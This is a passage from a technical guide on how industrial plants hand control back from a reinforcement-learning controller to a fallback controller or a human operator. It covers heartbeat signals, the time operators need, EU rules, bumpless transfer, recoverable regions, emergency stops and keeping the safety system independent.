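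### Why the plant's own control system should choose

One way engineers can connect an RL controller to a plant is to have it write setpoints straight to the equipment. The switch then has to send the RL software a message to stop. This fails if the software has frozen, the message gets lost or a bug stops the software from acting on it. Even when it works, the software may not read the message until its next step, which could be five minutes later in a system like BCOOLER.

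In the second arrangement, the RL controller can only request setpoints, and the plant's own control system chooses which setpoints the equipment receives. It uses the RL controller's values if three conditions hold: the switch is in the "RL" position, the RL controller has recently shown that it is running, and the values lie within the operating limits. Otherwise, it uses the fallback controller's values. Because the switch acts inside the plant's control system, any requests the RL software sends after someone presses it have no effect.

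BCOOLER's sites used the second arrangement. Luo and colleagues write that the project modified the building management system so that it could switch safely between its own rules and an outside controller's recommendations.

This design also makes the switch easier to trust. The selection logic is a few lines of ordinary code, which an engineer can inspect and test in full without knowing anything about neural networks. Retraining the RL controller doesn't change this code, so earlier evidence that the switch works still applies.

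Some buildings already have part of the mechanism. BACnet, a widely used communication standard for building automation, gives each value that a controller can command 16 priority slots, and the equipment uses the highest-priority slot that is filled. The standard reserves slot 8 for a manual operator, so an RL controller that writes to a lower-priority slot, such as slot 12, can't override a person's command. But a slot keeps its value until some device clears it. If the RL software writes to slot 12 and then crashes, its last setpoint stays in force and blocks anything in slots 13 to 16, which may include the fallback controller's commands. The plant's control system therefore has to clear the slot whenever RL control ends, and engineers should check that it does. In the distributed control systems of chemical plants, each control loop has a mode that determines whether its setpoint comes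 from an outside source or from the operator, and changing the mode has the same effect as the switch.

The second arrangement has weaknesses too. It adds software that can contain errors, and any change to that software, such as those made during BCOOLER's live tests, could break the switch without anyone noticing. It also depends on the plant's control system. If that system fails, neither the RL controller nor the fallback controller can run the plant. The local loops and the safety instrumented system then have to protect it, which is another reason to keep them separate.

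If the RL controller runs in the cloud, its commands have to enter the plant's network from outside. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out without giving any outside system lasting access to the plant. This suits software that only gives advice, but a closed-loop controller also has to send commands back. One compromise is a small program on the plant's side that collects the controller's latest request at each step, so that no outside system can open a connection. Closing that program's connection gives the plant a second way to cut off the RL controller, for example during a cyberattack.

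### The heartbeat signal

The plant's control system also has to know whether the RL controller is still running. Silence is ambiguous, because it can mean that the current setpoints are still the best ones or that the software has crashed. Engineers often solve this with a *heartbeat*, a small signal that software sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. It could go as follows, with illustrative figures:

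1. Every 10 seconds, the RL software adds one to a counter and sends the new number to the plant's control system.
2. The control system runs a timer, which goes back to zero whenever the number changes.
3. Just after 14:02:00, the RL server crashes. The number stays at 5,417 and the timer keeps running.
4. At 14:02:30, the timer reaches 30 seconds. The control system stops using the RL controller's values, gives control to the fallback controller, sounds an alarm and changes the display.
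5. At 14:06, the server restarts and the number begins to change again. The display shows that the RL controller is available, but the fallback controller stays in charge.
6. At 14:40, an operator who has found out why the server crashed re-enables the RL controller.

This is the simplest kind of trip, and a plant will want others that depend on how the RL controller behaves.

The heartbeat signal has to be a number that changes, such as a counter. Many control systems keep the last value they received, so a constant "1" for "running" would stay on the screen long after a crash. The timer that checks the heartbeat has to run in the plant's control system, because crashed software can't report its own crash. The part of the RL software that computes the actions should produce the heartbeat itself. If a separate program sends it, the counter can keep rising after the action computation has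 frozen.

Even a good heartbeat doesn't show that a request is based on current readings. If a sensor link freezes, the RL controller may keep sending requests on time using temperatures from an hour ago. BCOOLER had to make each decision from fresh readings within a minute. A plant can enforce a similar rule by having the RL controller attach the time of its readings to every request and having the control system refuse any request whose readings are too old.

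A shorter limit on the timer returns control sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the network loses 1% of the signals at random. With a signal every 10 seconds, there are 8,640 a day. If the control system acts after two missing signals in a row, it will wrongly end RL control almost once a day (8,640 × 0.01² ≈ 0.9). If it waits for three, that happens about once in four months (8,640 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.009 a day), and control returns only 10 seconds later. Real network faults come in clusters, so false alarms will be more frequent than this, and engineers should measure the losses on their own network before choosing the limit.

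As well as receiving the heartbeat, the plant's control system should send a signal back to the RL controller showing whether it is using the controller's requests. Without this signal, a controller that learns from live data may treat requests that had no effect as if the plant had carried them out.

A heartbeat shows only that the software is running. In the earlier example of the hot afternoon, the RL controller would have sent every heartbeat on time while the third chiller stayed off and the water warmed.

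### Google's eight mechanisms

The best-known published design is for Google's data centres, where an RL-like system in the cloud began to control the cooling directly. In 2018, Gamble and Gao listed eight safety mechanisms.

Two of these mechanisms acted before any command reached the equipment. In the first, the system estimated its confidence in each possible action and dropped those with low confidence. In the second, the system checked its choice against a list of safety limits from the data centre's operators, and the on-site control system then checked the command against its own limits. Gamble and Gao count these two checks as one mechanism. The on-site check matters more for the switch because it lets the site refuse a command.

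Two more ran all the time: continuous monitoring for breaches of the limits, and constant communication between the cloud and the site.

The other four dealt with leaving AI control. If the system broke a limit, control went automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. This transfer caused no sudden changes in the plant. Conventional rules on site were available as a backup. Finally, a human override was always available and took precedence over the AI, and operators could leave AI control at any time.

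This covers much of what a switch needs, but the account is a company blog post and omits details that someone copying the design would need. Gamble and Gao don't explain what the neutral state was or whether it differed from the backup rules. They also don't say how long communication could fail before the site acted, where the operators' switch was, or who could restore AI control afterwards, and they give no figures on how often operators used the switch. The system saved about 30% of the cooling energy on average, far more than BCOOLER did, so switching it off meant losing more savings, and operators may have felt more pressure to keep it on.

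Google does not seem to have published an update on how the system's safeguards have worked since. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google deployed DeepMind's neural networks across all its data centres from 2016 and cut cooling energy by 40%. This second-hand account doesn't separate the early recommendation system from the later one that controlled the plant directly.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, 2025) supports the general approach with a more recent deployment elsewhere, in which an RL controller ran the air-cooling units of a large working data centre in closed loop. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the controller saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy and broke no safety or operating limit. By the rule of thumb for quiet periods, that record is consistent with a breach about every 670 hours, so people still need a switch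 to take back control.

### BCOOLER's manual enabling

In BCOOLER's design, an operator had to enable AI control. Either the operator or the AI could then disable it, but only a manual switch could turn it back on.

So RL control was easy to end and hard to start. This is the right design, because ending it wrongly wastes a little energy, while starting it wrongly can put the plant at risk. The rule also protects the equipment when a fault comes and goes. If RL control resumed automatically, a network link that failed every few minutes would keep switching the plant between two controllers. These may disagree about how many chillers to run, so the chillers could start and stop too often.

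The drawback of manual re-enabling is that people forget to do it. If a link fails at 22:00 and nobody re-enables the RL controller until 08:00, the plant spends ten hours on the fallback controller. If the RL controller normally saves a tenth of the plant's energy, this wastes as much energy as running the plant for one extra hour. That is acceptable occasionally, but the loss becomes significant if this happens every night, for instance because the RL controller's limits conflict. Counting the hours under RL control each day would reveal the problem.

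Because control alternated daily during the tests, the sites changed controllers dozens of times, in both directions and in ordinary conditions, which gave them useful practice. Most plants will not alternate daily after the trial, and a switch that nobody has used for a year may have stopped working. Changing controllers regularly in quiet periods, perhaps once a week at first, would keep up the practice with very little effort.

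### How much time the operator has

A switch that works instantly can still be too late, because other steps also take time. The time available is the distance to the limit divided by the speed at which the process approaches it. For example, if water in the process is 3°C below its limit and warming by 0.2°C a minute, it will reach the limit in 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 minutes. Detection, decision, switching and recovery must together take less time than that.

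| Step | Minutes, with a check every 5 minutes | Minutes, with a check every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Longest wait for the next check of the temperature | 5 | 1 |
| The operator notices the alarm and looks at the readings | 4 | 4 |
| The operator decides to take control back | 2 | 2 |
| The operator reaches and uses the switch | 1 | 1 |
| The fallback controller acts and the water stops warming | 5 | 5 |
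| Total | 17 | 13 |

When the sensors are checked every five minutes, the water ends up 0.4°C above its limit even if the operator does everything right. Checking every minute keeps the peak 0.4°C below the limit. The plant's control system can check its own sensors every minute and raise the alarm while the RL controller keeps to its five-minute steps.

The two minutes of slack disappear if the water warms by 0.23°C a minute instead of 0.2°C. They also disappear if the alarm waits for three readings in a row to rule out sensor noise, since the first step then takes three minutes and the total comes to 15. The easiest delay to remove is an operator's phone call asking for permission, which on its own brings the total to 18 minutes if it takes five.

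Engineers can also shorten the decision by telling operators to switch first and investigate afterwards, since a takeover needs no diagnosis. Engineers should check for delays inside the fallback controller too. In the earlier example, its rules started another chiller only after the water had been above its setpoint for 15 minutes. If that count starts from zero at the takeover, the wait uses up the whole 15 minutes available here. Fixing this is part of keeping the plant stable after the switch.

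The same calculation gives the operating limits for the first weeks. The plant needs to keep a margin from its temperature limit equal to the total time multiplied by the fastest plausible rate of warming. With a total of 13 minutes and a worst case of 0.4°C a minute, the margin is 5.2°C. The RL controller shouldn't take the water closer to the limit than that until the total time comes down or the engineers learn that the water doesn't warm that fast. Keeping this margin reduces the energy saving at first.

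Some processes move too fast for people to intervene, however well engineers design the switch. If a process will reach its limit in two minutes, only an automatic trip will be fast enough. Even when the time budget gives operators long enough to act, they fail to respond correctly about one time in ten, by HSE's figures. The times in the budget are guesses until someone measures them on the night shift.

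### What the rules require

Two European laws and one set of official guidelines are relevant to the switch. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives its current text. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, sets safety requirements for machines. CISA, Australia's ASD and their partners have issued guidance on AI in operational technology (the systems that monitor and control physical equipment). The three cover different controllers, and the two laws do not yet apply to the designs in question.

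| Rules | Applies from | RL controllers within its scope |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III; 2 August 2028 for products under its Annex I | Only "high-risk" systems, which excludes most pure energy optimisers |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Controllers that are part of a machine, with extra rules for those whose behaviour evolves |
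| CISA guidance | Published 3 December 2025; voluntary | Machine learning in operational technology, including building management systems |

Article 14 comes closest to describing the switch. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". In a plant, a sensible reading is that stopping the RL controller must also leave the process safe. On the hot afternoon, a takeover would meet this requirement but a pause would not. Overseers must also be able to monitor the system, detect unexpected behaviour and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The supplier can build these measures into the product or specify them for the customer to implement, so the law allows a switch in the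 plant's own control system.

Whether a controller is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition in July. AI used only to optimise performance or efficiency, in ways unrelated to safety, no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026.

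Software like BCOOLER in an ordinary office building would therefore probably fall outside Article 14. A controller for a town's heating supply is more likely to be covered, because Annex III includes critical infrastructure, but it would still have to count as a safety component. An RL controller is harder to classify if its failure could hurt people when the plant's separate safety system also failed. The new wording doesn't settle whether a good safety system keeps such a controller out of the high-risk class, so owners of these plants need legal advice.

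Systems already in use before the rules start to apply are exempt until someone makes a significant change to their design, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't obvious what counts as a significant change for an RL controller that retrains every day. New weights from the same training procedure probably don't count, but a new reward or new kinds of action might.

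The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

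Several rules in the Machinery Regulation match the requirements for a good switch. Control devices must be clearly visible, and operators must be able to use them safely "without hesitation or loss of time and without ambiguity". The control mode an operator selects must override every other mode except the emergency stop. Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. If a machine has some autonomy and its behaviour evolves, people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe, and it must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must also make it possible to log interventions and versions of the safety software, and to keep these logs for five years.

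The rules for emergency stops are even stricter. The device must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not trigger one. BCOOLER similarly needed a manual switch before it could resume. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup for other protective measures, not a replacement for them, and exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

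These duties fall on the manufacturer, and each applies only where the machine has the corresponding hazard. A robot or packaging machine under RL control is clearly in scope. Machines that work together under common control can also count as one piece of machinery, so a whole chiller plant might qualify. Separate software that only sends setpoints to such a plant is less clearly covered. A controller that is trained in simulation and then stays fixed may be exempt from the extra rules for evolving behaviour, but not from the general ones.

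The CISA guidance has the widest scope but no legal force. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and it lists reinforcement learning among the techniques it covers. It recommends that every AI-enabled process have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, and that incident procedures explain how to bypass or replace the AI. It goes further than either European law in advising operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A plant that moves to closed-loop operation departs from that advice to some degree, and should be able to show that its time budget and automatic trips make up for it.

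The guidance is also useful when a plant buys its RL controller. The agencies recommend that contracts specify when the customer can disable AI features and keep control with the operator. They also recommend that buyers ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. A buyer can require that the switch keep working when the supplier's server is down, and ask for a demonstration before the controller sends its first closed-loop command.

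## Keeping the plant stable after the switch

A supplier can show in a minute that pressing its switch stops the RL controller's commands from reaching the equipment. Keeping the plant stable for the next hour is harder, because something else has to run it, starting from whatever temperatures, flows and running machines the RL controller left behind. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings, makes this point about automatic safeguards, which need a backup controller and a condition for switching to it as well as an alarm.

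### What runs the plant next

The plant's control system can hold the last commands, hand over to the fallback controller, hand over to a person, or shut the process down.

Holding the last commands is safest when they are setpoints, conditions change slowly and the local loops keep working. With a home heat pump, the consequences of a failure are mild. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) let an RL controller choose the thermostat setpoint in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. The manufacturer's own controls ran the compressor and fans to reach that setpoint, with or without the RL controller. The occupants wanted 18°C until 6 a.m. and 20°C after that, so if the RL software had crashed at 5 a.m. with the setpoint at 18°C, the house would have stayed cool until somebody noticed.

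Held commands can also become wrong because the plant changes. Luo and colleagues write that a temperature sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which gave supply water at 45°F, the warmest its limits allowed. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor while that setpoint was frozen, the supply water would have risen to 47°F. A pause therefore needs a time limit, perhaps half an hour, after which the control system switches to the fallback controller.

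The fallback controller is the best choice for most plants if, unlike the one at Yokkaichi, it can control the whole process. Manual control suits a process with few settings that need attention every quarter of an hour or so. Operators of a plant with as many settings as BCOOLER's need a written list of cautious values to enter at once, such as all three chillers on at 42°F. These values waste energy but give the operators time to think.

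Shutting down the plant suits processes that can stop quickly and safely, such as a packaging line. It is much less suitable for a distillation column, which can take hours or days to restart. A reactor that generates its own heat still needs cooling after its feed stops, so some of its equipment cannot safely be turned off.

| Next in control | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Last commands held | Steady processes with working local loops | Conditions change and the commands don't |
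| Fallback controller | Most processes that ran on conventional control before | It is badly tuned, or takes over too late |
| A person | Slow processes with few settings | Too many decisions, or nobody available |
| Plant shutdown | Processes that stop safely and restart easily | The stop itself causes harm or long downtime |

### Handing over a valve without a jump

Switching controllers can upset a plant even when both controllers work well, usually because of the memory inside the fallback controller. The output of a PI controller, the most common form of PID, is the sum of two terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the difference between the measured value and the setpoint. The integral term accumulates past errors, so it keeps growing as long as an error lasts.

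In this illustrative case, an RL controller holds a cooling-water valve at 62% open. The process is 2°C warmer than the fallback's setpoint, because running it warm saves energy. The fallback PI controller calculates in the background, with these results:

- Its proportional term is 5 points for each degree of error, which makes 10.
- Its integral term was 50 when the RL controller took over. It grows by 0.25 points a minute for each degree of error, so by 0.5 points a minute here.
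- The PI controller's output isn't moving the valve, so the error never shrinks. After 80 minutes, the integral term has drifted to 90.

If an operator now takes control back, the PI controller's output is 10 + 90 = 100, and the valve jumps from 62% to fully open. The rush of cold water could upset the process and leave less cooling water for other equipment.

*Bumpless transfer* prevents the jump as follows:

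1. At the moment of takeover, the control system reads the valve's actual position, 62%.
2. It calculates the proportional term from the present error, which gives 10.
3. It resets the integral term to the difference, 62 − 10 = 52.
4. The PI controller's first output is 10 + 52 = 62, so the valve stays where it is.
5. The integral term then grows from 52 by 0.5 points a minute, and the valve opens gradually until the process cools.

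In step 1, the control system should use the measured valve position rather than the RL controller's last request, because the plant's own checks may have changed that request.

Many controllers make this correction continuously. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of university course notes, describes an extra "tracking" input that pulls the idle controller's output towards the value in use. Sala (2023), in *Controladores PID con "tracking mode"*, gives the rule for the integral term *I*:

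rate of change of *I* = *K*ᵢ*e* + *K*ₜ(*u*ₐ − *u*)

Here *e* is the error, *u* is the idle controller's output, *u*ₐ is the value applied to the valve, and *K*ᵢ and *K*ₜ are constants. In the example, *K*ᵢ*e* is 0.5 points a minute. If *K*ₜ is 1 per minute, the two parts cancel when *u* is 62.5, so the valve would move only half a point at takeover.

Engineers still need to check that this feature is on. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* explains that its controller starts from the value in use when it returns to automatic control. For a controller with no integral term, it adjusts a constant called the bias instead, but one setting turns that adjustment off.

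"Bumpless" also has more than one meaning. In ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports that 99% of people in his plants use it to cover the setpoint too. They mean that the setpoint moves to match the measured value on the return to automatic control, and the controller does nothing until one of the two changes. This could be a serious mistake after a takeover from an RL controller, because the fallback controller would adopt the temperature 2°C too high as its new target and hold the process there. The specification should require the valve position to carry over and the setpoint to return to the fallback's own value.

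In another design, the controllers share one integrator instead of keeping separate memories. Each controller calculates only a change to the control signal, and the integrator adds up the changes. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) used this arrangement to switch between a PI controller and another kind of control law. The transfers were smooth both when the process was steady and when it was still changing.

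### When a smooth start is too slow

Bumpless transfer starts from the RL controller's last output, even if that output was a mistake. In the example, the valve opens by 0.5 points a minute, so it would take 76 minutes to open fully if the error stayed at 2°C. The jump might have been better for an operator who took over because the process was overheating. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to automatic safeguards, describes designs in which the backup takes over all at once. An immediate switch is appropriate when the plant is about to cross a limit.

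A *rate limit*, which caps how fast a command may change, is a compromise. The fallback controller calculates the new valve position without regard to the old one, and the valve moves there no faster than the limit allows. Going from 62% to 100% takes 19 minutes at 2 percentage points a minute, but less than 4 minutes at 10. Completing that movement within five minutes requires a limit of at least 7.6 points a minute. Engineers can use bumpless transfer for ordinary takeovers and the faster rate when the process is close to a limit, as long as operators know which one to expect.

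Setpoints need the same care, and a fallback controller can return to its normal setpoint in stages. In cold weather, the RL controller usually kept the Indiana house one to two degrees cooler than the occupants wanted. Setting the thermostat straight back to 20°C could have started the electric backup heater, which is much less efficient than the heat pump. On one mild morning, the RL controller itself avoided this by raising the setpoint in two stages, first from 18 to 19.5°C, which the heat pump could manage alone.

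Rule-based fallbacks also keep internal state in the form of timers, such as the 15-minute wait before the rules in the earlier example start another chiller. To avoid a delay after the switch, the rules can run in the background while the RL controller is in charge, so that any wait they require has already begun. If the water has been too warm for 20 minutes when the operator takes over, the rules start the chiller immediately.

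### Machines that cannot restart at once

Some equipment can't respond immediately, whichever controller is in charge. Suppose, with illustrative times, that an RL controller stops the third chiller at 13:10 and an operator takes over at 13:30. The water is at 44°F and warming by 1°F an hour, and the fallback rules call for the third chiller. Under a two-hour limit on switching chillers, like BCOOLER's, that chiller can't restart until 15:10. By then the water will be at about 45.7°F, above the 45°F limit, even though the switch and the fallback controller both worked correctly.

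The best protection is to restrict when the controller can stop a machine. Luo and colleagues note that a controller can safely turn off a chiller only if it can predict that the other chillers will provide enough cooling for the next two hours.

The plant's control system should also record when each machine last started and stopped, where both controllers can read it. Otherwise, the fallback controller could begin with blank timers and restart a chiller too soon. Operators also need to know whether the two-hour rule is a physical lockout or a way to reduce wear. If it only reduces wear, the extra wear from a single early start may be acceptable to keep a clinic cool.

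### The states a fallback controller can recover from

In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted fallback controller stands by while a better but less trusted one runs the plant, and a monitor chooses between them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it so that plants could upgrade their control software without stopping. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to learned controllers. The states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant inside its limits form the *recoverable region*. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, stress that the monitor has to hand over before the plant leaves this region, because the fallback controller guarantees nothing outside it.

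*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the region as the states from which the fallback controller keeps the plant within its limits for a set time and, by the end of that time, brings it to a smaller set of states where the controller can keep it indefinitely. The second condition excludes states from which the plant would still be within its limits after, say, ten minutes but drifting towards one of them.

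In another illustrative example, a process must stay at or below 30°C, and the fallback controller, once in charge, reduces the rate of warming by 0.04°C a minute every minute. If the process is warming at *r* degrees a minute at takeover, its temperature rises by another *r*² ÷ (2 × 0.04) degrees before the warming stops. Like a car's braking distance, this rise grows with the square of the initial rate.

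| Warming rate at takeover (°C a minute) | Minutes until warming stops | Further rise (°C) | Highest recoverable temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 29.9 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.5 | 29.5 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.0 | 28.0 |

At 29°C, the fallback controller can recover the process if it is warming by 0.2°C a minute, but not if it is warming by 0.4°C a minute. If engineers gave the RL controller the same 30°C limit as the plant, it could take the process to 29.5°C while the temperature was rising by 0.4°C a minute. If an operator then took over, the temperature would peak at 31.5°C.

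The operating limits therefore have to lie inside the recoverable region, with room for delay. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) and *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) both describe the common method of shrinking the region by the largest possible change in one time step. If an automatic check runs every minute, the process can warm by 0.4°C between checks, so the limit falls from 28.0 to 27.6°C. With a check every five minutes, it falls to 26.0°C. If a person has to notice the problem and use the switch, which took eight minutes in the earlier time budget, the limit falls to 24.8°C.

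The fallback controller also needs equipment with capacity to spare. *Learning When to Act* (2026) sets the threshold for switching to the backup below the point at which the backup's command would reach its maximum, so the backup keeps its full power to correct. If the RL controller has already opened a valve to 95%, the fallback controller can open it only five percentage points further. The operating limits should cover valve positions and the number of spare machines as well as temperatures.

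The region also changes with conditions, shrinking in a heatwave or when dirt makes a chiller less efficient. In the example of the stopped chiller, the fallback controller could have handled water at 44°F if the third chiller had been available. With a 100-minute wait, the water would have had to be below about 43.3°F. Limits that engineers set in a mild spring need rechecking before summer.

How strictly software should enforce the region depends on who chooses the moment of takeover. Kim and colleagues compare two methods that simulate what would happen if the fallback controller took over. The first, model predictive shielding, lets the main controller act only if the fallback could safely take over one step later. The second, gatekeeper, also accepts a safe takeover further ahead, so it interferes in no more situations than the first and sometimes in fewer. Suppose an RL controller is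 cooling an overheated process hard, and a gentler fallback could safely take over in ten minutes but not in one. Gatekeeper would let the RL controller continue. This makes sense if software controls the switch, but an operator could switch before the fallback can safely take over. A plant with a human override needs the stricter one-step test, even though it sometimes removes an RL controller that would have kept the plant safe.

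Proving where the region ends is difficult. Maderbacher and colleagues write that verification tends to be too cautious, which makes the region too small and causes unnecessary switches. Their software starts with a small proven region and extends it during operation. When the monitor blocks a command, the software checks whether the trusted controller could have handled the resulting state. If it could, the software adds that state to the region. If not, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would return the plant to safety.

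Few plants have a model good enough to prove which states the fallback controller can recover from. Engineers can instead map part of this region by experiment, switching to the fallback from easy conditions first and recording how far each reading moves before it settles. They should widen the RL controller's limits only after the fallback has recovered from states close to the new boundary. They can also ask the supplier for the information that *Towards Safe World Models* recommends designers report, including the safe states, the fallback's control authority, the longest delay and the sensors the fallback depends on.

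Switching back and forth between controllers too often is dangerous in itself. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) points out that switching between two controllers can make a process unstable even if each keeps it stable alone. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which reports a laboratory experiment with a pendulum on a cart, warns that poor switching can cause rapid oscillation and wear out the motor. To prevent this, the active controller in the experiment could keep control over a wider range of states than the range in which it could take over. In a plant, requiring operators to re-enable the reinforcement learning controller manually largely prevents such frequent switching.

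### Emergency stops

A takeover leaves the machines running. If a machine is about to injure somebody, a person has to stop the machine itself. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop:

- **Category 0** removes power from the machine's motors immediately, so they come to rest uncontrolled.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, and then removes the power.
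- **Category 2** also makes a controlled stop, but leaves the power on afterwards.

A risk assessment determines the stop category, according to Schneider Electric's summary of the rules. A small conveyor that halts within a second can use category 0. A heavy centrifuge might spin for many minutes without power, so it is safer to use category 1, in which the motor drive brakes it before power is cut. Category 2 suits routine stops, such as when a robot arm has to hold its load.

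ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, both of which end with the power off. The 1996 edition already required that a single human action trigger the stop. The emergency stop button is red on a yellow background, so the RL controller's off switch should look different.

Category 1 and 2 stops need a working controller to carry out the sequence, and it must not be the RL controller or anything on its server. In a chiller plant, for instance, the water pumps usually run for a few minutes after the compressors stop, which helps keep water from freezing inside the chillers. If the pumps depended on commands from an RL controller that had crashed, that protection would be lost. After a category 2 stop the machine still has power, so the stop should also end RL control. Otherwise, the RL controller could send a start command while someone is reaching into the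 machine.

Engineers also need to decide which machines each emergency stop covers. Cutting the power to a stirrer may protect a worker, but cutting it to the cooling pumps of a hot reactor could cause a worse accident.

### Keeping the safety system separate

The safety instrumented system protects the plant when the RL controller, the fallback controller and the operator have all failed to keep it within limits. Sha and colleagues divide a plant's possible states into normal operation, accidents, and hazardous states in between, and safety devices act when the plant leaves normal operation. Their example is a circuit breaker, which cuts off excessive current whatever the cause.

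This protection is lost if the safety system relies on the same parts as the controllers. Luo and colleagues found sensors at BCOOLER's sites that were stuck on one value. If the supply water sensor sticks at 43°F, the RL controller has room to save energy under its 45°F limit, so it lets the real temperature rise. Even if an operator takes over, the fallback controller reads the same sensor and does nothing. If the safety system reads it too, nothing stops the water from getting warmer.

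A sensor shared by the controllers and the safety system can make accidents much more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that the controllers let a process reach a critical limit once in ten years, and an independent safety system fails to act one time in a hundred. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. If a fault in a shared sensor causes one in ten of the cases where the process reaches the limit, the safety system cannot detect any of those cases, and accidents happen about once in 90 years.

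The safety system needs its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process. It has to keep working when the RL server and the plant network are down, and no login that the RL controller uses should be able to change the safety system's limits or bypass it.

The RL controller can also affect how often the safety system has to act. A controller rewarded for saving energy may settle close to the safety limit and cross it often. If the safety system had to act once a month instead of once in ten years, the accident rate in the example would rise to about one in eight years, even if the two systems shared no parts. The operating limits have to keep the RL controller well away from the safety system's trip points, and every activation should be investigated.

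### The upkeep of a fallback controller

A factory control system from Liveline Technologies, a Michigan company, always runs a PID controller as a fallback alongside the RL controller that recommends setpoints. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has controlled polymer processing for the car industry since 2023. The PID controller takes over if the RL controller is unavailable, produces a setpoint outside its range, or is overridden by an operator. Liveline has used the fallback while changing models, and in an early deployment where the RL controller's setpoints went beyond what operators were comfortable with, and production continued each time.

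The fallback, a tuned PID controller, also improved consistency. Gu and colleagues measure consistency with *C*pk, the distance from the average to the nearest specification limit divided by three standard deviations. It was 2.63 without control, 3.05 under the PID controller and 3.37 to 3.81 under the RL controllers. The PID controller therefore gave between a third and just over half of the RL controllers' improvement over no control. These figures come from the company's own dashboards, and the case without control was simulated.

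Running a PID controller in parallel doesn't by itself make the transfer smooth. A controller that calculates for weeks without controlling the plant builds up the integral drift described above, unless it tracks the values in use. Gu and colleagues report no interruptions but do not explain how their PID controller avoids the drift.

Keeping a fallback in this condition takes continuing work. A plant with 20 products on 10 lines needs more than 200 pairs of simulation models and RL controllers, and the PID settings may also differ by product and line. Liveline retrains its models an average of 3.2 times per product each quarter, and 68% of these cycles follow a change to the equipment or process. Each of these changes, about two per product each quarter, may also require new PID settings. Failed retraining adds to the need for a working fallback, because 22% of retrained models fail their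 tests and the system is designed to use the PID controller when no new model passes.

Finding people who understand the fallback should be possible at first. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97% of those that hold a process at its target used PID. Knowledge of a particular plant is easier to lose. Sha and colleagues describe a factory where the technician who wrote the control programs had left. The last attempt to change them had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars, so the line manager refused to install a proven improvement. A fallback that nobody has touched for two years could become just as hard to change.

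The fallback controller may also no longer suit the conditions in which it has to take over. BCOOLER often set the condenser water colder than the rules did, so the rules could take over with the plant in a state that seldom occurred under their control. The simplest check is to run the plant on its fallback controller for one day a month. If the RL controller normally saves a tenth of the energy, the lost savings come to about 0.3% of the plant's energy use, and engineers get fresh data for tuning.

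Retuning the fallback controller also changes the RL controller's limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) bases its safety argument on the backup controller and on how well the plant's behaviour is known, so the argument holds for any learned controller. Routine retraining therefore need not change the limits, as long as the new version can't drive the plant faster than the engineers assumed. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls for checking detection errors, delays and the ability to recover together after any part changes. In the numerical case above, suppose an engineer makes the fallback controller gentler to reduce valve wear, so that it reduces the warming rate by 0.02°C per minute each minute instead of 0.04°C. At the fastest warming rate, the process temperature now rises by 4°C after a takeover instead of 2°C,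 so every limit calculated from the old figure is 2°C too high.

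## Automatic removal of the controller

A manual switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time to use it. Since some processes move too fast for people, and operators miss some problems even when they have time, plants also need automatic trips. The switch and the trips should use the same selection logic in the plant's control system, so that engineers have only one transfer to test.

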